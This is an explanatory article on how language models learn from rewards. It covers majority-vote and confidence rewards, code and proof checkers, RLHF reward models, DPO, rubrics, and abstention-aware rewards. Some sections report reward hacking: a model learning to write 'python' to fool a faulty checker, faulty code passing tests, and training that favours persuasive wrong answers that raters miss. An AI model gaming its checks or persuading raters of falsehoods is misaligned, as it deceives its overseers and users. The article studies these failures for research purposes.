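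Ding works this out exactly for a simple model with two possible answers to each problem and votes among three attempts. If *p* is the starting probability of the favourite answer, collapse begins at roughly

*N* = 2.6 / (*λ*² · log(0.096/*F*)) problems, where *F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

Here *F* is the average push towards the favourite answer, 0.096 is its largest possible value, and *λ* is the effect of the shared parameter relative to that of a problem's own parameter. If *p* is 0.62 and *λ* is 0.1, collapse begins at about 490 problems. Doubling *λ* reduces this to about 120. If *λ* stays at 0.1, raising *p* to 0.73 increases the number to more than 4,000, and the simple model never collapses when *p* is above about 0.79.

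Ding also tested the idea in a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network, but the theory predicted poorly which runs would collapse, partly because the connections between problems changed during training. A large language model also has far more ways to push all its answers in one direction.

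### Attempts to avoid collapse

One remedy is to reward the model for varying its answers across a batch of problems. A large enough bonus stopped Ding's Transformer from giving every problem the same answer, but the instability then moved to another shared pattern, and accuracy still suffered.

In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) count every answer in proportion to its support instead of rewarding only the most common one. When no answer has much support, they treat all of them as wrong. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 problems. Its average score on six tests was 38.0% before training, 42.2% after training on a plain majority vote, 51.0% after training with their method and 51.4% after training on the correct answers.

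That near tie depends on two multiple-choice science tests, on which their method beat training with right answers. On the four mathematics tests alone, their method averaged 46.1% and training with right answers averaged 49.0%. With a second model, the averages across all six tests were 35.8% for their method and 39.6% for training with right answers.

*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) includes training runs in which the reward depended only on how short the answer was, not on correctness or confidence. Qwen3-8B's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 41.0% to 63.1%, compared with 62.6% after training that rewarded right answers. The original model may often have run out of space before finishing its answers, in which case learning to be brief would raise its score without improving its reasoning.

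Zhang and colleagues found that every run without right answers eventually got worse, so they stopped each one when its accuracy on a separate set of problems was highest. Measuring that accuracy required right answers, so the researchers used feedback about correctness to decide which version of the model to keep, even though the model itself received none. Llama-3.1-8B had no good stopping point because its performance declined from the start under every reward that didn't use right answers.

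Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward a model's answer when a second model assigns it a high probability, so the first model can't increase its reward just by becoming more confident. After this training, a small Qwen model beat its original version in 71.4% of comparisons on general requests, as judged by two other language models. Training on the model's own confidence instead gave 58.0%. Gorbett and Shirazi didn't test long training runs, in which other methods collapsed. The reward could also push a model to imitate the second model's mistakes, since familiar falsehoods can also get a high probability.

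### Rewards from running code or checking a proof

For some tasks, a program can check an answer that it would have struggled to find. A person may search for several minutes for a way to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) works. A program can check much computer code by running it against a set of tests, and the proof checker Lean can verify each step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language.

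He and colleagues call these external rewards and consider them more promising than intrinsic ones, because the check doesn't depend on what the model believes. If a model grows more confident in a wrong sum, the check still marks it wrong. These rewards are verdicts, in the sense used for other learners. The model still needs feedback about correctness, but a person no longer has to mark each answer.

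In an experiment with puzzles like the one above, He and colleagues had the model judge its own solutions. This reward falls between the two kinds, since the judgement comes from the model but concerns a sum it can work out. At around step 200 the judgements became less accurate, as the model began to find wrong solutions that passed its own checks. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model solved continued to rise. For a version trained to follow instructions, that share rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Rewarding confidence instead worked much less well.

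Automatic checks make mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of them. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a stored one hardly ever accept a wrong answer, but in one study they rejected 7% to 14% of right ones, often because of notation, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". Software tests tend instead to accept faulty code. In another study, an automated attacker found faulty code that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks it tried. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

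Training can tolerate a lot of random error in the reward. If a checker accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *b* of right ones, the useful part of the reward is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. When both error rates are 40%, a fifth of the signal remains, and right answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. With half reversed, no useful signal remained and the model didn't learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed.

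A checker error that the model can learn to trigger is far more damaging. In one controlled experiment, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. A similar drift happens with intrinsic rewards, where the model can also earn a high reward without being right.

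### Learning without feedback, or releasing what was there

Two findings suggest that uninformative rewards mostly bring out abilities that Qwen already had. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team report that they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on mathematics problems by 19.4% without any training, by putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the standard conversation format had lowered the model's score on MATH-500, and that much of its apparent gain from training only brought it up to the level it had already reached without that format.

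Accurate rewards probably brought out much of the same existing ability as random rewards. Accurate rewards raised the score by 29.1 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4, so only 7.7 points of the gain depended on accuracy. In a plain-language summary of *Spurious Rewards*, the researchers accept that scores can rise this way without the model learning new reasoning skills. They recommend that others include random rewards as a comparison and test more than one family of models.

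Releasing an ability that is already present can still count as learning. A student who knows two methods but often picks the wrong one learns something useful if she starts to pick the right one reliably, and she may do so without anyone marking her work. Sharpening has a similar effect on a model whose most probable answers are usually right, and the improvement remains after the rewards stop. These experiments show that this limited kind of learning doesn't require feedback during the final stage of training.

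Each model in these experiments had already learned from a huge amount of text, including many correct solutions, and some had been through further training, so the experiments don't show that a model can become good at mathematics without ever receiving feedback. He and colleagues found that the models that trained longest on majority votes before collapsing also gained the most from training on right answers. This pattern held across seven models from three families, which suggests that both methods depend heavily on what the models had learned earlier.

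Wu and colleagues' results on arithmetic problems are the best evidence here that accurate feedback can do more than bring out abilities a model already has. Before training, they had each model try every problem 16 times and recorded its best score as a rough measure of what it could already do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B exceeded that score when trained with accurate rewards, but never with random or inverted ones. Llama-3.1-8B didn't reach its own best-of-16 score even with accurate rewards.

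## How human ratings are turned into training

A program can check a sum, but it can't easily judge whether a summary is fair or a bedtime story is good. For requests like these, developers can use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to the same request, and people choose which they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate any answer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

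In *Lecture 7* of a Stanford course on language processing, Yang uses the example of summarising a news article about a magnitude 4.2 earthquake in San Francisco. The table shortens her three summaries and adds invented reward model scores.

| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| A: An earthquake in San Francisco caused minor damage but no injuries | 2 |
| B: A magnitude 4.2 earthquake in San Francisco caused massive damage | 1 |
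| C: The Bay Area has good weather but is prone to earthquakes and wildfires | −1 |

Summary B exaggerates the damage, and summary C leaves out the news. Raters compare summaries instead of scoring them because people's scores are inconsistent. Yang suggests B might score anywhere from 3.2 to 6.6, but most people would probably agree that it is worse than A.

### From comparisons to scores

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula that links scores to choices. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

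P(A beats B) = e^(*r*(A)) / (e^(*r*(A)) + e^(*r*(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. A scores 1 more than B, so it has a 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, chance of being the preferred summary. B scores 2 more than C and has an 88% chance of being preferred to C, while A has a 95% chance of being preferred to C. Chess ratings work the same way, and a difference of 1 here corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

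The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced, so that it outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. They train it on one comparison after another. For each, a program computes the penalty

−log P(preferred answer beats the other).

If the reward model gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B, the penalty is −log 0.73, or 0.31, when the rater prefers A and −log 0.27, or 1.31, when the rater prefers B. The program then adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise the score of the preferred answer and lower the other. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice the rater did not make, so a choice the model rated unlikely has a larger effect. Pretraining uses the same arithmetic, with the next word in place of the rater's choice.

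### Why people don't score every answer

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote 256,000 answers, each of which needed a score. A person who took a minute over each would need about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Training would have to wait for these ratings, and every new run would need new ones. Developers who train several versions of a model soon need millions of scores. A reward model can supply them almost immediately, including for answers that no person has seen.

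The score is then used as *h*(*x*, *y*) in the usual update rule. If the model writes the three earthquake summaries and the program subtracts their average score of 0.67, A gets +1.33, B gets +0.33 and C gets −1.67. Training makes B slightly more likely, even though it is false, because its score is above the average. Developers usually also add the penalty for drift, partly because the reward model's predictions are less reliable for answers unlike those that people compared.

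In this arrangement, human feedback trains the reward model, and the reward model's predictions serve as feedback for the language model. Most of the feedback the language model learns from is therefore an estimate of the rating a person would have given.

### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison shows which answer a person thought was better, but not whether either was correct. If a rater sees only B and C, she will probably choose B, and the data will show a false summary as the winner. The data would look the same if both summaries were accurate and B was just clearer.

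The scores have the same gap because they have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to all three scores in the table would leave every predicted choice unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the scores of all the answers to one request changes neither the predicted choices nor the best model under the drift penalty. So comparisons alone can't establish that an answer scoring 2 on one request is as good as an answer scoring 2 on another. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers their contractors had written averaged zero. Zero is then the score of a typical human answer, which may or may not be correct.

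Automatic checks and reward models differ when every answer is wrong. A program that checks sums gives eight wrong answers the same reward, so under GRPO the model learns nothing from them. A reward model will usually give them eight different scores, and training will favour the most appealing one. This is useful for essays, since no draft is perfect and training should favour the better ones, but on questions of fact it may only teach the model to give more appealing wrong answers.

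Raters could restore some of the missing information by also comparing each answer with "I don't know". A careful rater who knew the facts would rank "I don't know" above a false answer and below a correct one, so its score could serve as a zero point between the two. InstructGPT's raters also gave each answer a mark out of 7 and noted faults such as invented facts, but the reward model learned only from their rankings. A ranking also combines several qualities in one judgement, and while collecting the training data, OpenAI told the raters to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness.

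### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this approach to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. They were interested in goals that people can recognise but can't easily define or demonstrate. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. This usually took three to five seconds.

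With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the true score on eight robot tasks. On the seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, the systems improved substantially in most games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning, and they never got past the first level of Q*bert. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than a standard method trained on the game's own score. The standard method seldom overtook another car by chance, so it seldom earned points, whereas the raters also favoured clips in which the car was only getting closer to another.

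The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no score existed, without anyone demonstrating a backflip or writing down what one was. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes the comparisons as 900 bits of feedback, the most that 900 choices between two clips can carry.

Christiano and colleagues also found that the timing of feedback matters. In one test, they used simulated raters and collected all the comparisons at the start of training. A system playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced endless rallies. The early clips came from an unskilled player, so the reward model had learned little about good play. Collecting comparisons throughout training would have given the reward model examples of the system's current behavior. To allow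 for careless raters, the researchers also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which limits the predicted probability of any choice to 95%.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the same steps to a language model that summarised Reddit posts. InstructGPT then extended them to almost any customer request. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned its model GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 requests. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 requests. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the reward model learned from between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus any ties.

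Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, which suggests that GPT-3 already had most of the ability to write such answers.

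Contractors who had supplied none of InstructGPT's training data preferred its answers about as often as those who had supplied it. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the raters. These models predicted the remaining raters' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a reward model predicted a new rater's choice almost as well as another rater would have.

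These results are strong evidence of what people like but weaker evidence of correctness, because the test measured the same kind of preference that the training had rewarded. InstructGPT had also learned from demonstrations, so the 85% result is not due to ratings alone.

### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the best model under a drift penalty and solve it for the reward:

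*R*(*y*) = *β* · log(*p**(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) + *β* · log *Z*.

Here *p** is the best model and *p*₀ the starting one. *Z* is the same for every answer to a given request, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The developers can therefore use the model's own probabilities to give each answer the score *β* · log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)), which measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. They put these scores into the Bradley-Terry penalty and adjust the language model itself.

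At the start, every score is zero and the predicted chance of each choice is 50%. If *β* is 0.1, raising the preferred answer's predicted chance to 73% requires its probability, relative to the other answer's, to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In an answer of 100 tokens, this requires each token to become only about 10% more probable.

On summaries of Reddit posts, the language model GPT-4 rated DPO's summary above a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning with a reward model. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The advantage is modest, and the largest model tested had only 6 billion parameters, but DPO is much simpler to run.

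DPO also makes it less clear what counts as feedback. In the Reddit experiment, people had compared summaries from a different, similarly trained model, so nobody had judged the learner's own summaries. These pairs of better and worse summaries were closer to positive and negative examples than to feedback. A basic version of DPO collects no judgments of the new answers that the model begins to write, so it could in principle have the same problem as the Pong player. Developers can avoid this by having people compare the trained model's answers and then training it again on those comparisons.

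### Written comments as a richer signal

A comparison records that a rater prefers A to B, but not why. A comment such as "the article mentions only minor damage" identifies the mistake and implies the correction, which largely solves the credit assignment problem.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a method in which a model revises its summaries using people's written comments, and researchers fine-tune on the best of several revisions. With only 100 comments, the resulting summaries beat human-written ones 51% of the time, give or take five percentage points. The rate was 44% after fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries and 35% for InstructGPT without this extra training.

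The comments seem to have helped, but the advantage over unrevised summaries was small. In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the method with comments 57% of the time, again with a margin of error of five points. The method also depends on a model that can already understand a comment and act on it. The model ultimately learns from a corrected answer, so the comment works by producing a good demonstration. Writing a comment takes longer than making a choice, and 100 comments probably wouldn't cover the range of requests InstructGPT had to handle.

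### How developers combine ratings and checks in 2026

Developers now choose the source of the reward to suit the task. Automatic checks work for much of mathematics and coding. But as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, developers may also want to reward style, consistency or a suitable length, which a check of the final answer doesn't cover. For open-ended tasks, recent work has turned to rubrics, lists of criteria that another language model applies to each answer. A program combines the results into a single reward.

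A rubric for the earthquake article might give one point for the place, one for the magnitude and two for an accurate account of the damage. Summary A would earn three points and B two. Unlike a comparison, the rubric scores each answer on a fixed scale and can penalise B specifically for the false claim. But the judging model has to detect that claim, so the quality of the reward depends heavily on the judge.

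*JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of feedback for tasks without automatic checks. Some researchers have reported better results from rubrics on tasks such as following instructions. Developers can also use rubrics to generate artificial comparisons, or use people's comparisons to train a model that writes rubrics. Much of this work assumes that a rubric derived from a model answer is about as informative as one written by an expert. If so, deriving rubrics this way would save experts a good deal of time.

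Replacing human raters with a model is reasonable only if the two usually agree. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having people and GPT-4 judge the same pairs of summaries. On one set of pairs, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% of the time and people agreed with each other 65% of the time. On a set with a clearer difference in quality, the figures were 85% and 87%. GPT-4 was therefore about as good a stand-in as another person on this task, though checking this required human ratings, and agreeing with people doesn't guarantee that a judgment is correct.

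People still supply ratings for the newest models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes three kinds of work done by crowd workers: choosing between answers, evaluating safety, and adversarial testing, in which they try to make the model misbehave. People also set the standard for the overall training, which aims to match the model's behaviour to a written set of values that Anthropic calls a constitution. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human preferences among the data used after pretraining, alongside demonstrations and data for reinforcement learning. Google gives the same list for its Gemma 4 models.

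It is harder to establish how much of the final reward comes from people. OpenAI says changes to grading during reinforcement learning helped make GPT-6 Astra better aligned, but a grader can be a person, a model or a program. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* (December 2025) classed Google's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed" because Google's wording left open whether its list of methods was complete.

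## Tests of whether rating a model's answers teaches more than showing it good ones

A language model can learn to follow instructions from example answers alone, and each example provides far more information than a rating. In April 2023, two researchers argued that developers still need ratings because imitating correct answers can teach a model to make things up.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on InstructGPT, made the case in a talk summarised by the technology news site The Decoder. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg repeated and extended the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). Goldberg uses "reinforcement learning" for any training in which something outside the model scores the model's own answers.

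### Imitating an answer the model doesn't know

Goldberg gives little weight to the common complaint that imitation penalises a model for wording a good answer differently from the demonstrator. He takes the lack of negative feedback more seriously, and his argument about it is an informal version of the theorems on negative examples. He puts most weight on Schulman's point that the demonstrator doesn't know what the model knows.

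Schulman gives the example of a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. A contractor writes the correct answer, "Solo". If the pretraining text mentioned the film, fine-tuning on this answer teaches the model to respond with something it has already learned. If the text never mentioned it, fine-tuning still makes "Solo" more probable, with a larger update. The penalty, −log *p*, is 0.11 if the model gave the answer a probability of 0.9, but 6.9 if it gave 0.001.

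The model might memorise this one answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it might learn a general habit of producing a likely-sounding title whether or not it has any information about the film. The contractor can't prevent this, because the same demonstration can help one model and harm another. Conversely, Goldberg points out that a model trained to copy another model's answers may learn to say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered.

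Suppose the model answers the question itself and gets 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". A model that has read about the film might say "Solo" nine times out of ten and average 0.8 points. A model that hasn't might guess correctly once in fifty attempts and average −0.96. Scoring therefore discourages guessing only in the second model, without anyone having to find out beforehand what either model knows.

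For this to help with new questions, the model needs some internal sign of whether it knows the answer. Schulman thinks it has one, at least for simple questions. He also thinks demonstrations can teach a model how to express doubt, and reinforcement learning can teach it when. Goldberg adds that a model that never writes "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it, so developers may have to demonstrate the phrase first.

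Goldberg limits the argument to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge. It doesn't apply when the user supplies a text to summarise or asks for a story. He also writes that the argument "provably holds", which is too strong. The argument depends on whether training a model on individual answers it doesn't know teaches it a general habit of guessing, which only experiments can show.

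### InstructGPT's mixed results

A reader of Goldberg's essay objected that InstructGPT's results were evidence against its argument. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes InstructGPT as making up facts less often than GPT-3, with rates of 17% and 41% of answers. But a version trained only on demonstrations, without the RLHF that InstructGPT also had, made things up in 8%. Ouyang and colleagues put InstructGPT's rate at 21%.

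These rates come from tasks such as summarising, where the model was given the source text and only had to avoid adding to it. Schulman and Goldberg's argument doesn't cover such tasks, so the result doesn't refute it. But the result does show that adding human ratings can make a model invent information more often. One possible reason is that OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness.

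Another reader replied that the demonstration-trained model did better only at the largest size, and by a small margin. Ouyang and colleagues chart the rates for each size without printing the figures, but the pooled rates make this claim doubtful. The overall gap is 9.4 percentage points, so if the three sizes counted equally and demonstrations had no advantage at the two smaller ones, the gap at the largest would have to be at least 28 points.

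TruthfulQA is a set of 817 short questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. It is closer to what Schulman and Goldberg had in mind because the model has to answer from memory. The table gives the percentage of answers that models trained as judges rated both true and informative.

| Parameters | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19.3 | 26.7 | 28.5 |
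| 6 billion | 18.6 | 25.3 | 46.4 |
| 175 billion | 25.1 | 27.1 | 68.9 |

Here RLHF helped a great deal, except in the smallest model. Human judges also rated it an improvement on GPT-3, though Ouyang and colleagues describe those gains as small but significant. The questions are also about popular myths, so a model may do well by rejecting falsehoods it has read, which is different from admitting that it has read nothing on the subject.

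The ranking changed when the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. The largest demonstration-trained model then avoided falsehoods in 85% of its answers, compared with 61% for InstructGPT. But that model was mostly declining to answer, since only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 32% for InstructGPT. A variant of InstructGPT whose reinforcement learning didn't mix in ordinary pretraining text did better than both, with 94% of its answers avoiding falsehoods and 59% both true and informative. Because the results depend so much on the instructions and the training recipe, they can't establish whether ratings make models more truthful than demonstrations do.

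### Whether fine-tuning can teach the missing fact

Another objection to Schulman's argument is that fine-tuning on "Solo" might simply teach the model the film's name. This is reasonable, since pretraining teaches facts using the same calculations.

In 2024 Gekhman and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model on factual questions and varying the share of answers it didn't already know. The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it made more mistakes on other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of unknown answers it had learned. So the objection is partly right, because the model did learn new facts, but it also became worse at using what it already knew. Stopping the training early avoided much of the damage.

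Kang and colleagues, also in 2024, found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those fine-tuning answers are confident, the model produces confident guesses. If the researchers replace them with "I don't know", the model becomes more likely to give that answer.

This supports Schulman's diagnosis but weakens Goldberg's conclusion that developers "must use RL". Demonstrations can teach a model to admit ignorance if developers choose them to fit that model, which requires asking it questions and checking its answers against ground truth. The model then learns only by imitation, but the choice of demonstrations depends on feedback about the correctness of its own answers.

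### Why a right-or-wrong score rewards guessing

Scoring a model's answers doesn't necessarily discourage it from making things up either. Kalai and colleagues explained in 2025 that giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else rewards guessing, because "I don't know" always gets 0 and a guess might get 1. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. They were mainly concerned with the benchmarks developers use to compare models, most of which score answers this way, but the same reasoning applies to rewards in training.

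The remedy is to make wrong answers cost more than abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

points from answering. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). A penalty of 1 point gives a break-even confidence of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

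Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, since the right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use. Someone playing a quiz may want a guess at 30% confidence, but someone asking about a drug dose probably doesn't. The calculation assumes that the model can estimate its chance of being right. If it is right only 60% of the time when its internal signals correspond to 90% confidence, it will still answer too often.

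### A reward that separates errors from abstentions

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested such a reward by training models on factual questions with GRPO. One version of the reward gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, and one answer is right, four are wrong and three are "I don't know". Under the three-way reward the average is −0.375, so "I don't know" scores above average and becomes more likely. If four answers are right and one is wrong, the average is +0.375 and "I don't know" becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain more only when its wrong answers outnumber its right ones, which matches the break-even confidence of 50%. Under the two-way reward, abstaining scores the same as an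 error, so it can never be above average. Wei and colleagues found that the two-way reward soon drove abstentions almost to zero.

The models answered four sets of questions, with and without documents that might contain the answer. The table gives average percentages for Llama-3.1-8B. The remaining replies were abstentions.

| Training | Right, from memory | Wrong, from memory | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
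|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 37.7 | 54.1 |
| Demonstrations | 24.8 | 75.2 | 41.1 | 58.9 |
| Demonstrations including "I don't know" | 19.9 | 33.5 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| RLHF | 20.7 | 57.8 | 42.9 | 49.6 |
| Two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 |

The results on answering from memory are the closest test of Schulman's prediction, and they support it. Training on demonstrations that all gave correct answers made the model wrong more often and right less often, and it stopped abstaining.

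For the row with "I don't know", the researchers had the model answer each training question 256 times and changed the demonstration to "I don't know" if it never got the question right. Answering from memory, the resulting model abstained on 47% of questions, compared with 49% for the model trained with the three-way reward. But the model trained with the reward answered 11 percentage points more of the questions correctly and 13 points fewer incorrectly. It had evidently learned better when to abstain, as Schulman expected from scoring.

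Being scored was not enough to guarantee improvement, though, since RLHF did worse than no further training when the model answered from memory. The two-way reward produced the most right answers but raised errors from 53.1% to 63.3%, because the model now guessed at everything. With documents, replacing the two-way reward with the three-way one cut errors from 47.7% to 18.8% but lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

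The difference was greatest on questions that hardly any method could answer. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 84.5% of them and got the other 15.5% wrong, while models trained on demonstrations or the two-way reward were wrong nearly every time. Larger models may gain less from the three-way reward, which reduced Llama-3.3-70B's errors from 28.6% to 21.0%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns *a* points, right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, the break-even confidence is (1 + *a*)/2. The model's behaviour on one set of questions, with documents, changed in the direction this formula predicts:

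| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining gives the best balance, but they measured balance with the same values that reward uses, subtracting wrong answers from right ones and counting abstentions as zero. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, with 51.6 points per 100 questions compared with 49.2. The experiment shows that developers can adjust how cautious a model is, but it doesn't establish how cautious a model should be.

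The checker also has to be accurate. In the main experiments, a language model judged the answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced this judge with a simple rule-based program, the model being trained abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. The program probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording, so the model was seldom rewarded for answering.

Another result suggests that imitation can affect more than factual recall. After training the models on factual questions, the researchers gave them school mathematics problems. The model trained on demonstrations got 16.3% right, down from 83.0% before training, and the one also shown "I don't know" as an answer abstained on 91.3%. The model trained with the three-way reward got 84.6% right. The demonstrations may have taught the model to give short answers without working them out, but the experiment didn't test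 this explanation.

### When judging is easier than producing

Scores may also help for a reason unrelated to gaps in a model's knowledge. In 2025 Swamy and colleagues studied why using a reward model to score a language model's new answers often works better than DPO, which doesn't use one. This is puzzling because a reward model can't contain any information about people's preferences that their comparisons lacked, so DPO should do just as well.

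The explanation they found most convincing is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. For example, it is easier to check a way of making 24 from four numbers than to find one. A learner may therefore need fewer examples to become a good judge than to become a good writer. Once the reward model has learned to judge, the language model can try many answers and shift towards those that score well, which narrows the search for a good way of writing.

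If scoring new answers helps because judging is easier than producing, the advantage should disappear when the two are about equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tested this with summaries. Scoring new answers helped with ordinary summaries but not with two-word summaries, where a writer has few choices and judging is not much easier than writing. This is good evidence for the explanation in that task. However, the experiment tested two ways of using comparisons between answers, and no model learned only from demonstrations.

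Wei and colleagues made a related comparison using factual questions that came with documents. After DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs, Llama-3.1-8B was wrong 51.1% of the time. Repeating DPO with pairs made from the model's newer answers cut this to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. When new answers were scored continuously, the error rate was 18.8%. Feedback on the model's current answers seems to matter here, as it did for the Pong player that had learned only from early clips.

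For questions of fact, judging an answer is easier than producing one only if the judge can look it up. A rater who has never heard of the Han Solo film and can't look it up is no more able to confirm the title "Solo" than to supply it. If she gives the model a point because the title sounds plausible, she rewards the guessing that Schulman hoped scoring would prevent.

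## What language models learn when their raters are mistaken

A rating records what a person believes about an answer, so a rater who believes a confidently stated falsehood will approve it. The update rule doesn't correct for such mistakes, so training can increase the share of answers that people approve without increasing the share that are correct.

Suppose raters give 1 point to every answer they believe and 0 to the rest, and a model can write in two styles. In a plain style it is right 60% of the time, and raters catch all its errors. In a persuasive style it is right only 50% of the time, but raters miss 30% of its errors. The plain style earns 0.60 points per answer on average. The persuasive style earns

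0.50 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.65,

so training favours it even though it is wrong more often. It would keep earning more until its accuracy fell below about 43%.

On a question the model can answer, the right answer still earns 1 point, while a persuasive error averages 0.3. But when the model doesn't know the answer, a persuasive error earns more than "I don't know", which earns nothing. Deducting a point for each answer the rater rejects would help, since a persuasive error would then average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points. If raters missed more than half of these errors, though, persuasive guessing would again score higher on average than "I don't know".

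### Random mistakes and shared blind spots

Raters who make random mistakes do less harm than raters who make the same kind of mistake every time.

| Raters' mistakes | Plain style (60% right) | Persuasive style (50% right) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 30% of all judgements wrong, at random | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 30% of persuasive errors missed | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Random mistakes shrink the plain style's lead from 0.10 points to 0.04 but don't reverse it. Detecting the lead then takes about six times as many ratings, which is expensive but possible. Developers can also have several people rate each answer. If each person is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of nine is wrong about 10% of the time and the majority of 25 less than 2%.

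Raters make a systematic mistake when they miss persuasive errors, because whether they notice an error depends on how the model writes, which training can change. Collecting more ratings only measures more precisely how often raters approve answers with these errors. A reward model trained on those ratings gets better at predicting the raters' mistakes. A majority vote doesn't help if all the raters miss the same errors.

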